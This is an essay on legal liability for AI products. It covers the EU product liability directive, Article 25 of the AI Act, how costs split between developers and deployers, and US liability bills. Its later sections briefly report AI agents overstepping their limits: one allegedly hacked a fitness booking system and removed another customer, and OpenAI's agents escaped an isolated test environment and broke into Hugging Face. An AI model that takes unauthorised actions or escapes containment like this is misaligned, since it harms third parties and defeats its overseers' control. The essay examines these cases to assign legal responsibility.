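*Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025), a commentary on the case, points out that the new directive keeps the same wording about names, so the judgment should also guide courts applying it. The judgment could matter for American AI developers, which often serve European customers through a subsidiary with the same name. An injured customer could probably sue that subsidiary as a manufacturer, even if the parent company in California did all the training. Since Brexit, British courts may consider both judgments but do not have to follow them.

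Neither case settles who is liable when a product carries the names of two unrelated firms. A travel company might offer an AI booking agent under its own name, with a line below naming the developer of the underlying model. The travel company looks like an apparent manufacturer of the whole agent. The developer also allowed its name to appear, but it could argue that the line describes only one part, like a chip maker's sticker on a laptop. That seems the better reading, though a developer that put its logo across the top of the screen would have a weaker case.

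### What a claimant has to prove

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither law, and the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Software now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. The same should apply to a firm that has a product made for it, or that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product.

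Suppose a furniture chain sells a home assistant under its own brand, using software from another company. The assistant turns on an empty oven, and the fire does €30,000 of damage to a customer's kitchen. The chain is strictly liable as a manufacturer if the customer proves that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

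Someone with a burnt kitchen and no access to the software could find it very hard to prove that an AI system was defective. Under the directive, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the chain to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the chain fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, and an assistant switching on an oven in the middle of the night may well qualify.

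Even with the logs, experts may be unable to explain why the software did it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the fire, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The chain can then try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that a guest turned on the oven by hand.

The chain would gain little by arguing that nobody had programmed the assistant to behave this way because, according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Extensive warnings would not protect the chain from liability either, since warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would give much more weight to developers' disclosure of their products' failures.

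A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. How much this defence protects AI developers may depend largely on whether courts apply it to a particular dangerous behaviour or to the well-known fact that models sometimes behave unpredictably. If they apply it to unpredictability in general, the defence would seldom succeed. Member states may depart from it within limits, and Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that Finland's draft law does not offer it.

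### Which losses count

Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive doesn't cover property that the victim uses only for work, or data used for work, even if the victim also uses that data privately. As in Britain, it also excludes damage to the defective product itself. The old €500 threshold for property damage has gone.

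A victim can recover financial losses that result from one of these kinds of damage, such as wages lost because of an injury. But financial loss alone is not enough, and neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy. Victims can still rely on other laws for those.

PocketOS would get nothing under the directive for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was for business. The retired couple who fell for the fake bank would get nothing either, since they lost only money.

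Many AI agents will handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not stop a bank in Europe from doing the same with purely financial losses, though other laws might. But the bank could not use a contract to avoid paying for an injury or for lost family photographs, because a firm cannot contract out of its liability to victims under the directive.

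### Free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who writes a small model for fun and posts it online for anyone to use and change is not liable if it proves defective. If the furniture chain builds that model into its home assistant, the chain is liable for the model's defects, but the student still is not.

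The directive covers products that a business gives away, because a supply can be commercial even if it is free. The preamble treats the supply of software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

This leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers open-weight models released by companies. A company might give away a model to attract customers to its paid services, which looks like a commercial activity. The exemption also covers only software that people can freely run, study, change and share, and some open-weight licences restrict who can use a model or what they can use it for. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, discusses a simpler case, a free tool on a company's website, and leans towards thinking that the exemption would not cover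 it, because the business setting matters more than the price. Januschewsky is not certain, and the courts have not yet decided.

### Few countries were ready

The directive binds governments rather than companies, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had done so: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

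Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, bringing the total to at least four. The total may be higher, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were also well advanced in the summer. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

In a country that misses the deadline, the courts will generally keep applying the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive where they can. Someone injured there by a branded AI product may have to argue about whether software is a product, an argument that someone with the same injury could avoid in a country that met the deadline.

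### What Article 25 of the AI Act does

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, also ties legal duties to the name on a system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer that only uses a system has lighter duties.

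Under Article 25, a firm that puts its name or trade mark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider. It must make sure the system meets the Act's standards for risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. It must also keep technical documentation, have the system assessed and register it. Its name and contact address must appear on the system or in the accompanying documents, much as a sponsor gives an assay office an address.

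The original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it reasonably needs. The two firms can also divide the duties differently by contract.

These are duties to regulators. A provider that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 25 gives an injured person no right to damages. In that respect it resembles the act of 1363, whose penalties went to the King.

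A breach could still help a victim who sues under the product liability directive. If a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume it was defective. One example in the preamble is a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation.

The EU has postponed the start of the duties for credit-assessment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design.

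### A bank's logo on another firm's system

Suppose that in 2028 a German bank buys a new credit-assessment system from a Dutch developer, which has already put it on the market. The bank adds its own logo and invites customers to use the system through its app.

A customer applies for a €20,000 loan. The system confuses her with a bankrupt person of the same name and rejects her. She borrows elsewhere at 11% interest instead of the bank's 6%, which costs her about €1,000 more in the first year.

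Under the AI Act, the bank became the provider by putting its logo on the system. The developer is no longer the provider of the bank's version, though it must help the bank meet its duties. A regulator can investigate whether the bank checked the system properly, and the customer can ask the bank to explain the part the system played in its decision, but none of this gets her the €1,000.

The product liability directive doesn't help the customer either. Although the bank is an apparent manufacturer and the developer is the actual one, she has lost only money. She would do better under data-protection law, where her claim would not depend on the logo. That law can entitle people to compensation when a firm's unlawful handling of their personal data, including inaccurate data, causes them a loss.

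Suppose the system also searches her phone for payslips, and a fault deletes her family photographs. A specialist charges €600 to recover them. The directive does cover this loss, so if she proves her case, she can claim the €600 from either firm. The bank can't avoid paying by referring her to the developer, nor can the developer avoid it because the product carries the bank's logo. Their contract and national law determine which firm ultimately bears the cost.

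British and American law would be less helpful to her, mainly because it is uncertain whether their product rules cover software or lost data.

| Law | Bank that adds its logo | Original developer | Customer's €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Liable as a manufacturer | Still liable as a manufacturer | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Becomes the provider | Stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate | No damages |
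| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Liable if software counts and the bank held itself out as the producer | Liable if software counts | Not covered |
| US third Restatement, section 14 | Liable if software counts and the bank distributes the system as its own | Liable as the actual manufacturer if software counts | Usually not covered |

The bank could avoid most of this by showing the developer's name instead of its own logo. It would then normally be a deployer under the AI Act, and the directive would no longer treat it as a manufacturer because of its name. The customer would know who the developer was and could still sue it for the €600. But if the developer were a start-up that had since gone bankrupt, she would have lost her claim against the bank, which could pay. A goldsmith could not legally avoid responsibility in this way, because he needed a mark to sell his silver.

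## Who pays when one firm builds a model and another deploys it?

A deployer can have to pay for harm caused by a model even if its logo isn't on the product. Under the new EU directive, a person injured by an AI product can often claim the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer, and the two firms then divide the cost. Their contract may make the deployer pay most of it, even if the developer was mainly at fault. A bill in the US Senate would restrict such contracts and usually make the developer pay first.

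How blame is divided depends on how the deployer obtained the model and what changes it made. Suppose a Belgian heating company sells a controller for household boilers that uses a language model to read residents' messages and adjust the settings. A tenant complains that her flat is cold. The controller turns up the hot water instead of the radiators, and her next shower scalds her badly.

### A model used unchanged over the internet

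In the simplest arrangement, the controller sends each message to the developer's computers and acts on the reply. The developer controls the model's training and safeguards and decides when to replace it. The heating company controls the rest of the system. It wrote the instructions and let the model adjust the hot water, and it could have fitted a valve that kept the shower at a safe temperature regardless of the model's output.

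Neither firm can easily detect the problem alone. The developer may see an order to set "channel 2" to 75 degrees without knowing that channel 2 is a shower, though it might notice the same mistake across many customers. The company knows what channel 2 is but sees only its own boilers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under those principles, both firms would have duties here.

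The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the product liability directive, reaches a similar result by treating the model as a component. A component can be anything, including software, that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. If a defective component makes the product defective, the victim can claim from the maker of either. Their liability is joint and several, so the tenant can recover full compensation from the heating company even if the model caused the whole problem. London goldsmiths who sold silver made by an outworker were in much the same position as the heating company.

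Unlike the heating company, the developer can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in instructions from the product's manufacturer. If the heating company had programmed the controller to treat every complaint about the cold as a request for hotter water, the developer would have a good defence.

The developer might replace the model overnight, and the mistake might appear only in the new version. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The preamble to the same law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), gives the example of a smart television sold as including another firm's video app. If the app later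 becomes defective, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker. By the same reasoning, the heating company is probably liable for the new version of the model, even if it never had a chance to test it.

Other kinds of harm, such as defamation, fall under national law. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew its search box was automatically generating defamatory suggestions, and could be liable if it didn't. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, expect courts to apply the same principle to firms that develop, adapt or deploy language models. A firm that ignores complaints would then be much more likely to be held liable than one that never received any.

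### A model that the deployer fine-tunes

Now the heating company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its engineers' service records. Some of the records come from factories, where water at 75 degrees is normal, and the model learns to set household boilers to that temperature too.

The company chose the records and could have checked them, so it had the most control over this mistake. It would have had less control over some other effects of fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg point out that even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. A developer that has watched thousands of customers fine-tune its model may know more about that danger than any of them.

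Under the directive, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into use. Product safety law may define what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases the risk or changes the nature of the risk. Simple repairs do not count. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period in which victims can normally claim.

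The heating company is already the manufacturer of the controller, so this rule changes little for it. The rule matters more to a firm that fine-tunes models and sells them for others to build on.

Whether a developer remains liable for a modified model depends largely on whether the modification was "outside the manufacturer's control". The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs it, authorises it or consents to it. Many developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's own computers, so they could remain liable for defects that their customers introduce. A developer might argue that it only supplied the tools, since the preamble distinguishes between consenting to another firm's component and merely making it technically possible to add one. But a developer that carries out the training itself has done more than make the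 modification possible.

The AI Act separately governs when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties to regulators. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a high threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

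If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to become a provider. A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations would be 20,000 times too small. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. If the developer in this example kept its figure secret, a customer could become a provider with a run only a sixth as large.

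According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a firm above the threshold need only document its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they apply only to the AI Act, so a firm below the threshold can still be liable to an injured person.

Hacker and Holweg, responding to a draft of the guidelines, would keep the threshold but add a check on the likely consequences. They argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Fine-tuning on a small set of hateful or biased text can make a model much more harmful, and removing its safeguards may take hardly any computing power. Under their test, a firm that did either would normally become a provider. Connecting the model to an ordinary company archive would not make a firm a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might.

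They also want the two laws to match, so that a firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. That would make the law simpler and works with their own test, but it would work badly with the Commission's threshold, because a firm could make a model dangerous with a fine-tuning run too small to reach that threshold. A court could follow the Commission's statement that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, and use the directive's own test of new or increased hazards.

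Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models to decide which firm caused a particular harm. If only the modified model sets showers to 75 degrees, the company that modified it should pay. If the original does so too in a statistically significant number of tests, its developer should pay, and if both contributed, both can be liable. The comparison could also help with the directive's defence for modifiers whose changes did not affect the defective part of the product. This defence is easy to apply to a bicycle with a new battery but hard to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout it.

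The tests would work less well for rare failures. If the original model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The original may also no longer exist if the developer has replaced it. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary store of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, a court would presume that the original was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would require new legislation. A store of valuable models would attract thieves, but a developer could instead show its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence.

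### Open weights that the deployer alters

In the third arrangement, the heating company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. A safeguard in the model blocks requests to raise the water temperature, even legitimate ones, so the company alters the weights to remove it.

The company now controls both the model and the boiler, and only the company can detect the problem. The developer can't see the requests, repair the company's copy or switch it off. Teichmann explains that the AI Act relaxes some duties for developers of open models because they have given up control over later use.

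The company is liable to the tenant as the manufacturer of the controller. The developer probably isn't, if its original model would have refused any instruction that would scald someone. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make the company install it, and the preamble excuses manufacturers for a lack of safety updates when supplying or installing them is beyond their control. A developer that released the model outside any commercial activity is exempt anyway.

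However, the developer decided how difficult the safeguard would be to remove and whether to release the weights. Hacker and Holweg note that a manufacturer can sometimes be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse, and cite a 1995 Ohio judgment that treats such a failure as a possible design defect. Their comparison test wouldn't detect this fault, because the unaltered model passes. Courts have not yet decided whether an easily removed safeguard is a defect.

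If the developer is outside Europe, the directive lets the tenant claim from the firm that imported the model or from the developer's appointed representative in the EU. If she can't identify such a firm, she can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month is itself liable, so a business that passes on other firms' models has a good reason to keep records.

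### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

A claimant could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A claim over a defect would not require proof of carelessness. The harm could be purely financial, so the retired couple who fell for the fake bank might have a claim. PocketOS might not have one, because the bill gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, and does not mention companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

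The bill defines a developer broadly, as anyone who designs or produces an AI system, so the heating company would probably count as the developer of its controller. The rules for deployers would better fit, for example, an American landlord who licenses a complete boiler-control system from its developer and installs it in 40 flats.

The landlord would become liable as a developer by intentionally misusing the system and so causing the harm, or by substantially modifying it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. A change that only reduces risk does not count. A landlord who used the system as intended but carelessly ignored complaints about the water would not become liable as a developer, though a tenant could still sue for negligence under state law.

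If an open-weight model's licence allows anyone to alter it, the developer has arguably authorised every alteration, or at least anticipated it. Under this definition, removing the safeguards might then not make another company a developer, and the original developer would remain exposed to liability. A court could avoid this result by ruling that general permission to alter a model does not cover making it dangerous.

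If the landlord had done nothing wrong and the developer was in court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the landlord from the case at the landlord's request. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the landlord could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. The landlord could then claim the money and legal costs back from the developer. That right would be worth little against a bankrupt firm, so landlords would have a reason to choose suppliers that were likely to stay in business.

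The bill is less clear when both parties were at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Limiting each party to its own portion seems to contradict joint and several liability. If the landlord was 30% to blame for a $100,000 injury, a court would have to decide whether the tenant could collect $100,000 from the landlord or only $30,000. If the developer could not pay, the rule about standing in would often settle that question.

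The bill would also bar courts from enforcing some contract terms. According to a summary by its sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, these are terms that waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The ban would apply to contracts between developers and deployers and to their terms for consumers. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for some liability caps. It is uncertain whether the ban would cover an indemnity, since that leaves the developer liable to the victim.

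Finally, a foreign developer, like a foreign sponsor in Britain, would have to appoint a local agent before making its system available in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and agree in writing to accept legal papers. The Attorney General would keep a public register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one.

An agent makes a foreign developer easier to sue but doesn't have to pay the developer's debts. The EU directive goes further by making some representatives liable themselves. Neither approach helps much against a foreign group that posts a model online and disappears, because an American court could forbid the group to release more models but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

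### What a cap in the contract changes

Suppose an injury costs 100,000, the developer is 70% at fault and the deployer 30%, and the law makes them jointly and severally liable. Their contract limits what the developer owes the deployer to 10,000. Both can afford to pay.

If the victim sues the deployer, she collects 100,000. If the cap is valid, the deployer can recover only 10,000 from the developer and pays the other 90,000 itself, three times its fair share. If the cap is void, the deployer recovers 70,000 and pays 30,000. The victim is fully compensated in both cases because she never agreed to the cap.

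If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer pays her 100,000 and recovers the deployer's 30% share. It still bears 70,000, even though the cap is valid, because the cap limits claims by the deployer and the deployer has not made one. A developer that wants protection whichever firm the victim sues therefore also needs an indemnity, under which the deployer reimburses it for anything it pays above 10,000.

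| Whom the victim sues, and the contract | Victim's uncompensated loss | Deployer's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, cap enforced | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Deployer, cap void | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Developer, cap enforced but no indemnity | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Developer, cap and indemnity enforced | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer, cap and indemnity void | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

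The cap can hurt the victim if the deployer is poor and she has no claim against the developer, perhaps because she can sue only under her contract with the deployer. A deployer with 40,000 could collect only the capped 10,000 from the developer, so it could pay her at most 50,000. Without the cap, it could claim 70,000 from the developer, and if the court settled both claims together, she could recover everything.

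A cap also affects whether anyone fixes the model. If a repair costing 40,000 would prevent the injury, a developer that expects to pay 70,000 will make it, but one that expects to pay 10,000 will not. The deployer would contribute, since it stands to lose 90,000. But when the losses are spread across a thousand deployers, each may wait for the others to pay.

A cap on the developer's liability can still be sensible. A developer may charge a recipe app and a boiler company the same price for each request without knowing which is which. The boiler company knows that an error could scald someone and can insure against that risk, so it might reasonably accept a cap in return for a cheaper service. This argument works best for large deployers that can negotiate. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which presents a model bill for American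 states, objects that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. Its bill would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto another business.

The EU directive protects victims from contractual limits but leaves claims between the firms mostly to national law. It expressly allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against the supplier of a defective software component if the supplier was a small business, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff, when it first marketed the component. This helps small suppliers win customers that might otherwise worry about having to sue them. The directive has no rule on whether a large developer can obtain the same waiver. A heating company could argue that an exception for small suppliers would be pointless if every supplier could have it. The developer could reply that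 national law has always allowed businesses to divide their risks by contract.

### The case for each answer

The main argument for making developers pay is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg observe that one developer can fix a problem at its source, while a thousand deployers would each have to work around it. If the repair costs the developer €400,000 and each workaround costs €5,000, the thousand workarounds would cost €5 million. The Future of Life Institute adds that only frontier developers control their models' design, training data and safety mechanisms.

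The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, partly to help victims prove fault under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

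Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her point is a reasonable objection to more safety rules, but the Act does not itself entitle a victim to damages. Hacker and Holweg think a breach of the Act could support a claim under some national laws, including Germany's, though the victim would usually still have to prove fault.

A better objection is that the developer can't fix everything at the source. For example, it can't fit a valve to a shower it doesn't know about. If developers had to pay for every accident, they might forbid customers to use their models for boilers or medicine. Or they might raise the price for everyone, and then low-risk customers such as the recipe app would help pay for injuries caused by riskier products.

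One argument for making the deployer pay is that it chose the task, profits from it and can watch the results. The victim also probably knows who the deployer is. A deployer that expects to pay for accidents will look for a safer model, which gives developers a commercial reason to build one. But this works only if deployers can judge how safe models are and have several to choose from, and many deployers are small. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app in Austria, thinks the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software. A one-person business without insurance could rarely pay for a €100,000 injury, even if the law required it to.

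Making both firms liable is probably best for the victim. The tenant doesn't have to work out whether the model or the controller caused her burns before she can collect, and if one firm is bankrupt she can turn to the other. The two firms, which have the logs and the contract, can then argue about their shares. Each also keeps some reason to prevent the next accident, unless a cap has removed most of the developer's share.

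The drawback is that one firm may have to pay for the other's fault. If the developer vanished, a small deployer that was 30% to blame would have to pay the developer's 70,000 as well as its own share. That is harsh, but somebody has to bear the loss, and unlike the tenant, who chose neither firm, the deployer chose its supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance.

This reply is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer did not choose the companies that downloaded the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes an exception for a model that a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters. But people remove the safeguards from open-weight models so often that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The developer might therefore remain liable as the manufacturer of a model that strangers made dangerous.

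## Should developers be liable without proof of fault?

There is a good case for making AI developers strictly liable when agents they control harm outsiders, but a weaker one when a stranger misuses a model. In both situations, a developer that could not afford to pay for a disaster would have too little reason to prevent it. Strict liability would therefore need to be combined with compulsory insurance or extra damages after smaller accidents.

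### What American courts have allowed

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, alleging that the app had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product, and that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not ready to accept that at such an early stage.

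The ruling was important because American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025). Makers of self-driving systems had also avoided liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

But the Florida judge only let Garcia try to prove that the app was defective. She and the defendants, Character Technologies and Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to. Even under "strict" product liability, American claimants often have to show that a safer design was practical, which can be nearly as hard as proving carelessness.

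By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In October the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and so caused her death. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies over harm to minors.

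Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability for AI in general. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges probably wouldn't do so under current law if they saw AI as socially useful. Without it, claimants would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model.

### When an agent acts unprompted

An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer to make room.

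If he had done this himself, a prosecutor could have inferred his intent from his actions. But he had only asked for a place in the class, and the agent's developer presumably knew nothing about it. The agent chose the method, but it is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it or treat its choice as anyone else's intent. The main American hacking law requires intent, and perhaps nobody had it in a case like this. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that lawmakers had written the intent requirement for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

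The customer who lost her place could sue for negligence without proving intent, but she would need to show that somebody had been careless. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that spent $200,000 investigating a break-in by an agent might therefore have trouble recovering the money, even if nobody disputed whose agent it was.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much more serious. The test environment they escaped from was supposed to be isolated, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

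The break-in happened before any release, so a mark struck at release would not have covered it. Product liability fits poorly too, because OpenAI had not yet put the product on the market. Similarly, a hallmark does not help a neighbour whose house burns down because of a silversmith's furnace.

The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) might help the neighbour. In that case, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a nearby coal mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule, anyone who keeps something likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

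Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that strict liability could cover an AI agent that escapes from a test. For this rule to apply, the activity must be dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. An unreleased model with advanced hacking skills could meet the second condition, but a popular chatbot probably would not.

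The harder problem may be that the American rule deals with physical harm, so it would cover an agent that opened a dam but might not cover one that copied a database. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Courts or legislators would have to extend the rule to digital damage for it to help a company like Hugging Face.

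### Four proposals

Congresswoman Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers liable for harm their agents caused, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties most need a new law, because they have no contract with the developer.

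The AI Agent Accountability Act, the Senate bill on hacking by agents from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators liable under criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham. When Hawley announced the bill, he spoke of "reckless" design, which normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. But Stanciuc describes the test as whether the developer put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. A developer that tried to isolate its agents but overlooked an obvious gap might fail that test without having been reckless.

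New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot did not injure the user, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that the bill would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots as well as to developers. An injured user could claim damages and legal costs. The bill passed its first committee by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before a second committee in mid-November.

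The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill for legislators to copy. The bill would make developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, and would exempt deployers and users. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions.

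The institute would also bar developers from arguing that a model had "acted on its own". Haykel recounts a case in which Air Canada made a similar argument. The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved passengers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

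| Proposal | Trigger | Who is liable | Standard | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | An agent causes harm | Developer | Strict liability | Harm to third parties in particular |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An agent hacks a system | Developer and operator | Reasonable limits for developers, recklessness for users | Harm from hacking |
| New Jersey A5607 | Use of a chatbot causes injury | Developers and distributors | Strict liability | Injury to users |
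| Future of Life Institute model bill | A frontier model causes a catastrophe | Frontier developers | Strict liability | Catastrophic harm only |

If another company suffered a break-in like Hugging Face's, the CLAIM Act would probably help it most. The company could use the Senate bill if it showed that the developer had failed to set reasonable limits. The New Jersey bill would not apply because the company was not using a chatbot, and the damage would probably be too small for the institute's bill.

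A family like the Wans would probably need the New Jersey bill. The daughter was using ChatGPT herself, so she might not count as a third party under the CLAIM Act, and her case involved no hacking. The institute's bill would not cover one death on its own, but it would add up harm over any 12-month period, so a developer might become strictly liable if courts traced at least 100 deaths in that time to its model's medical advice. If there were fewer, the families would have to rely on other laws.

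### The case for strict liability

An injured person seldom knows how a developer trained or tested its model. The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden. That overstates the problem, because American courts can order developers to hand over documents and can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. For such an inference, Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

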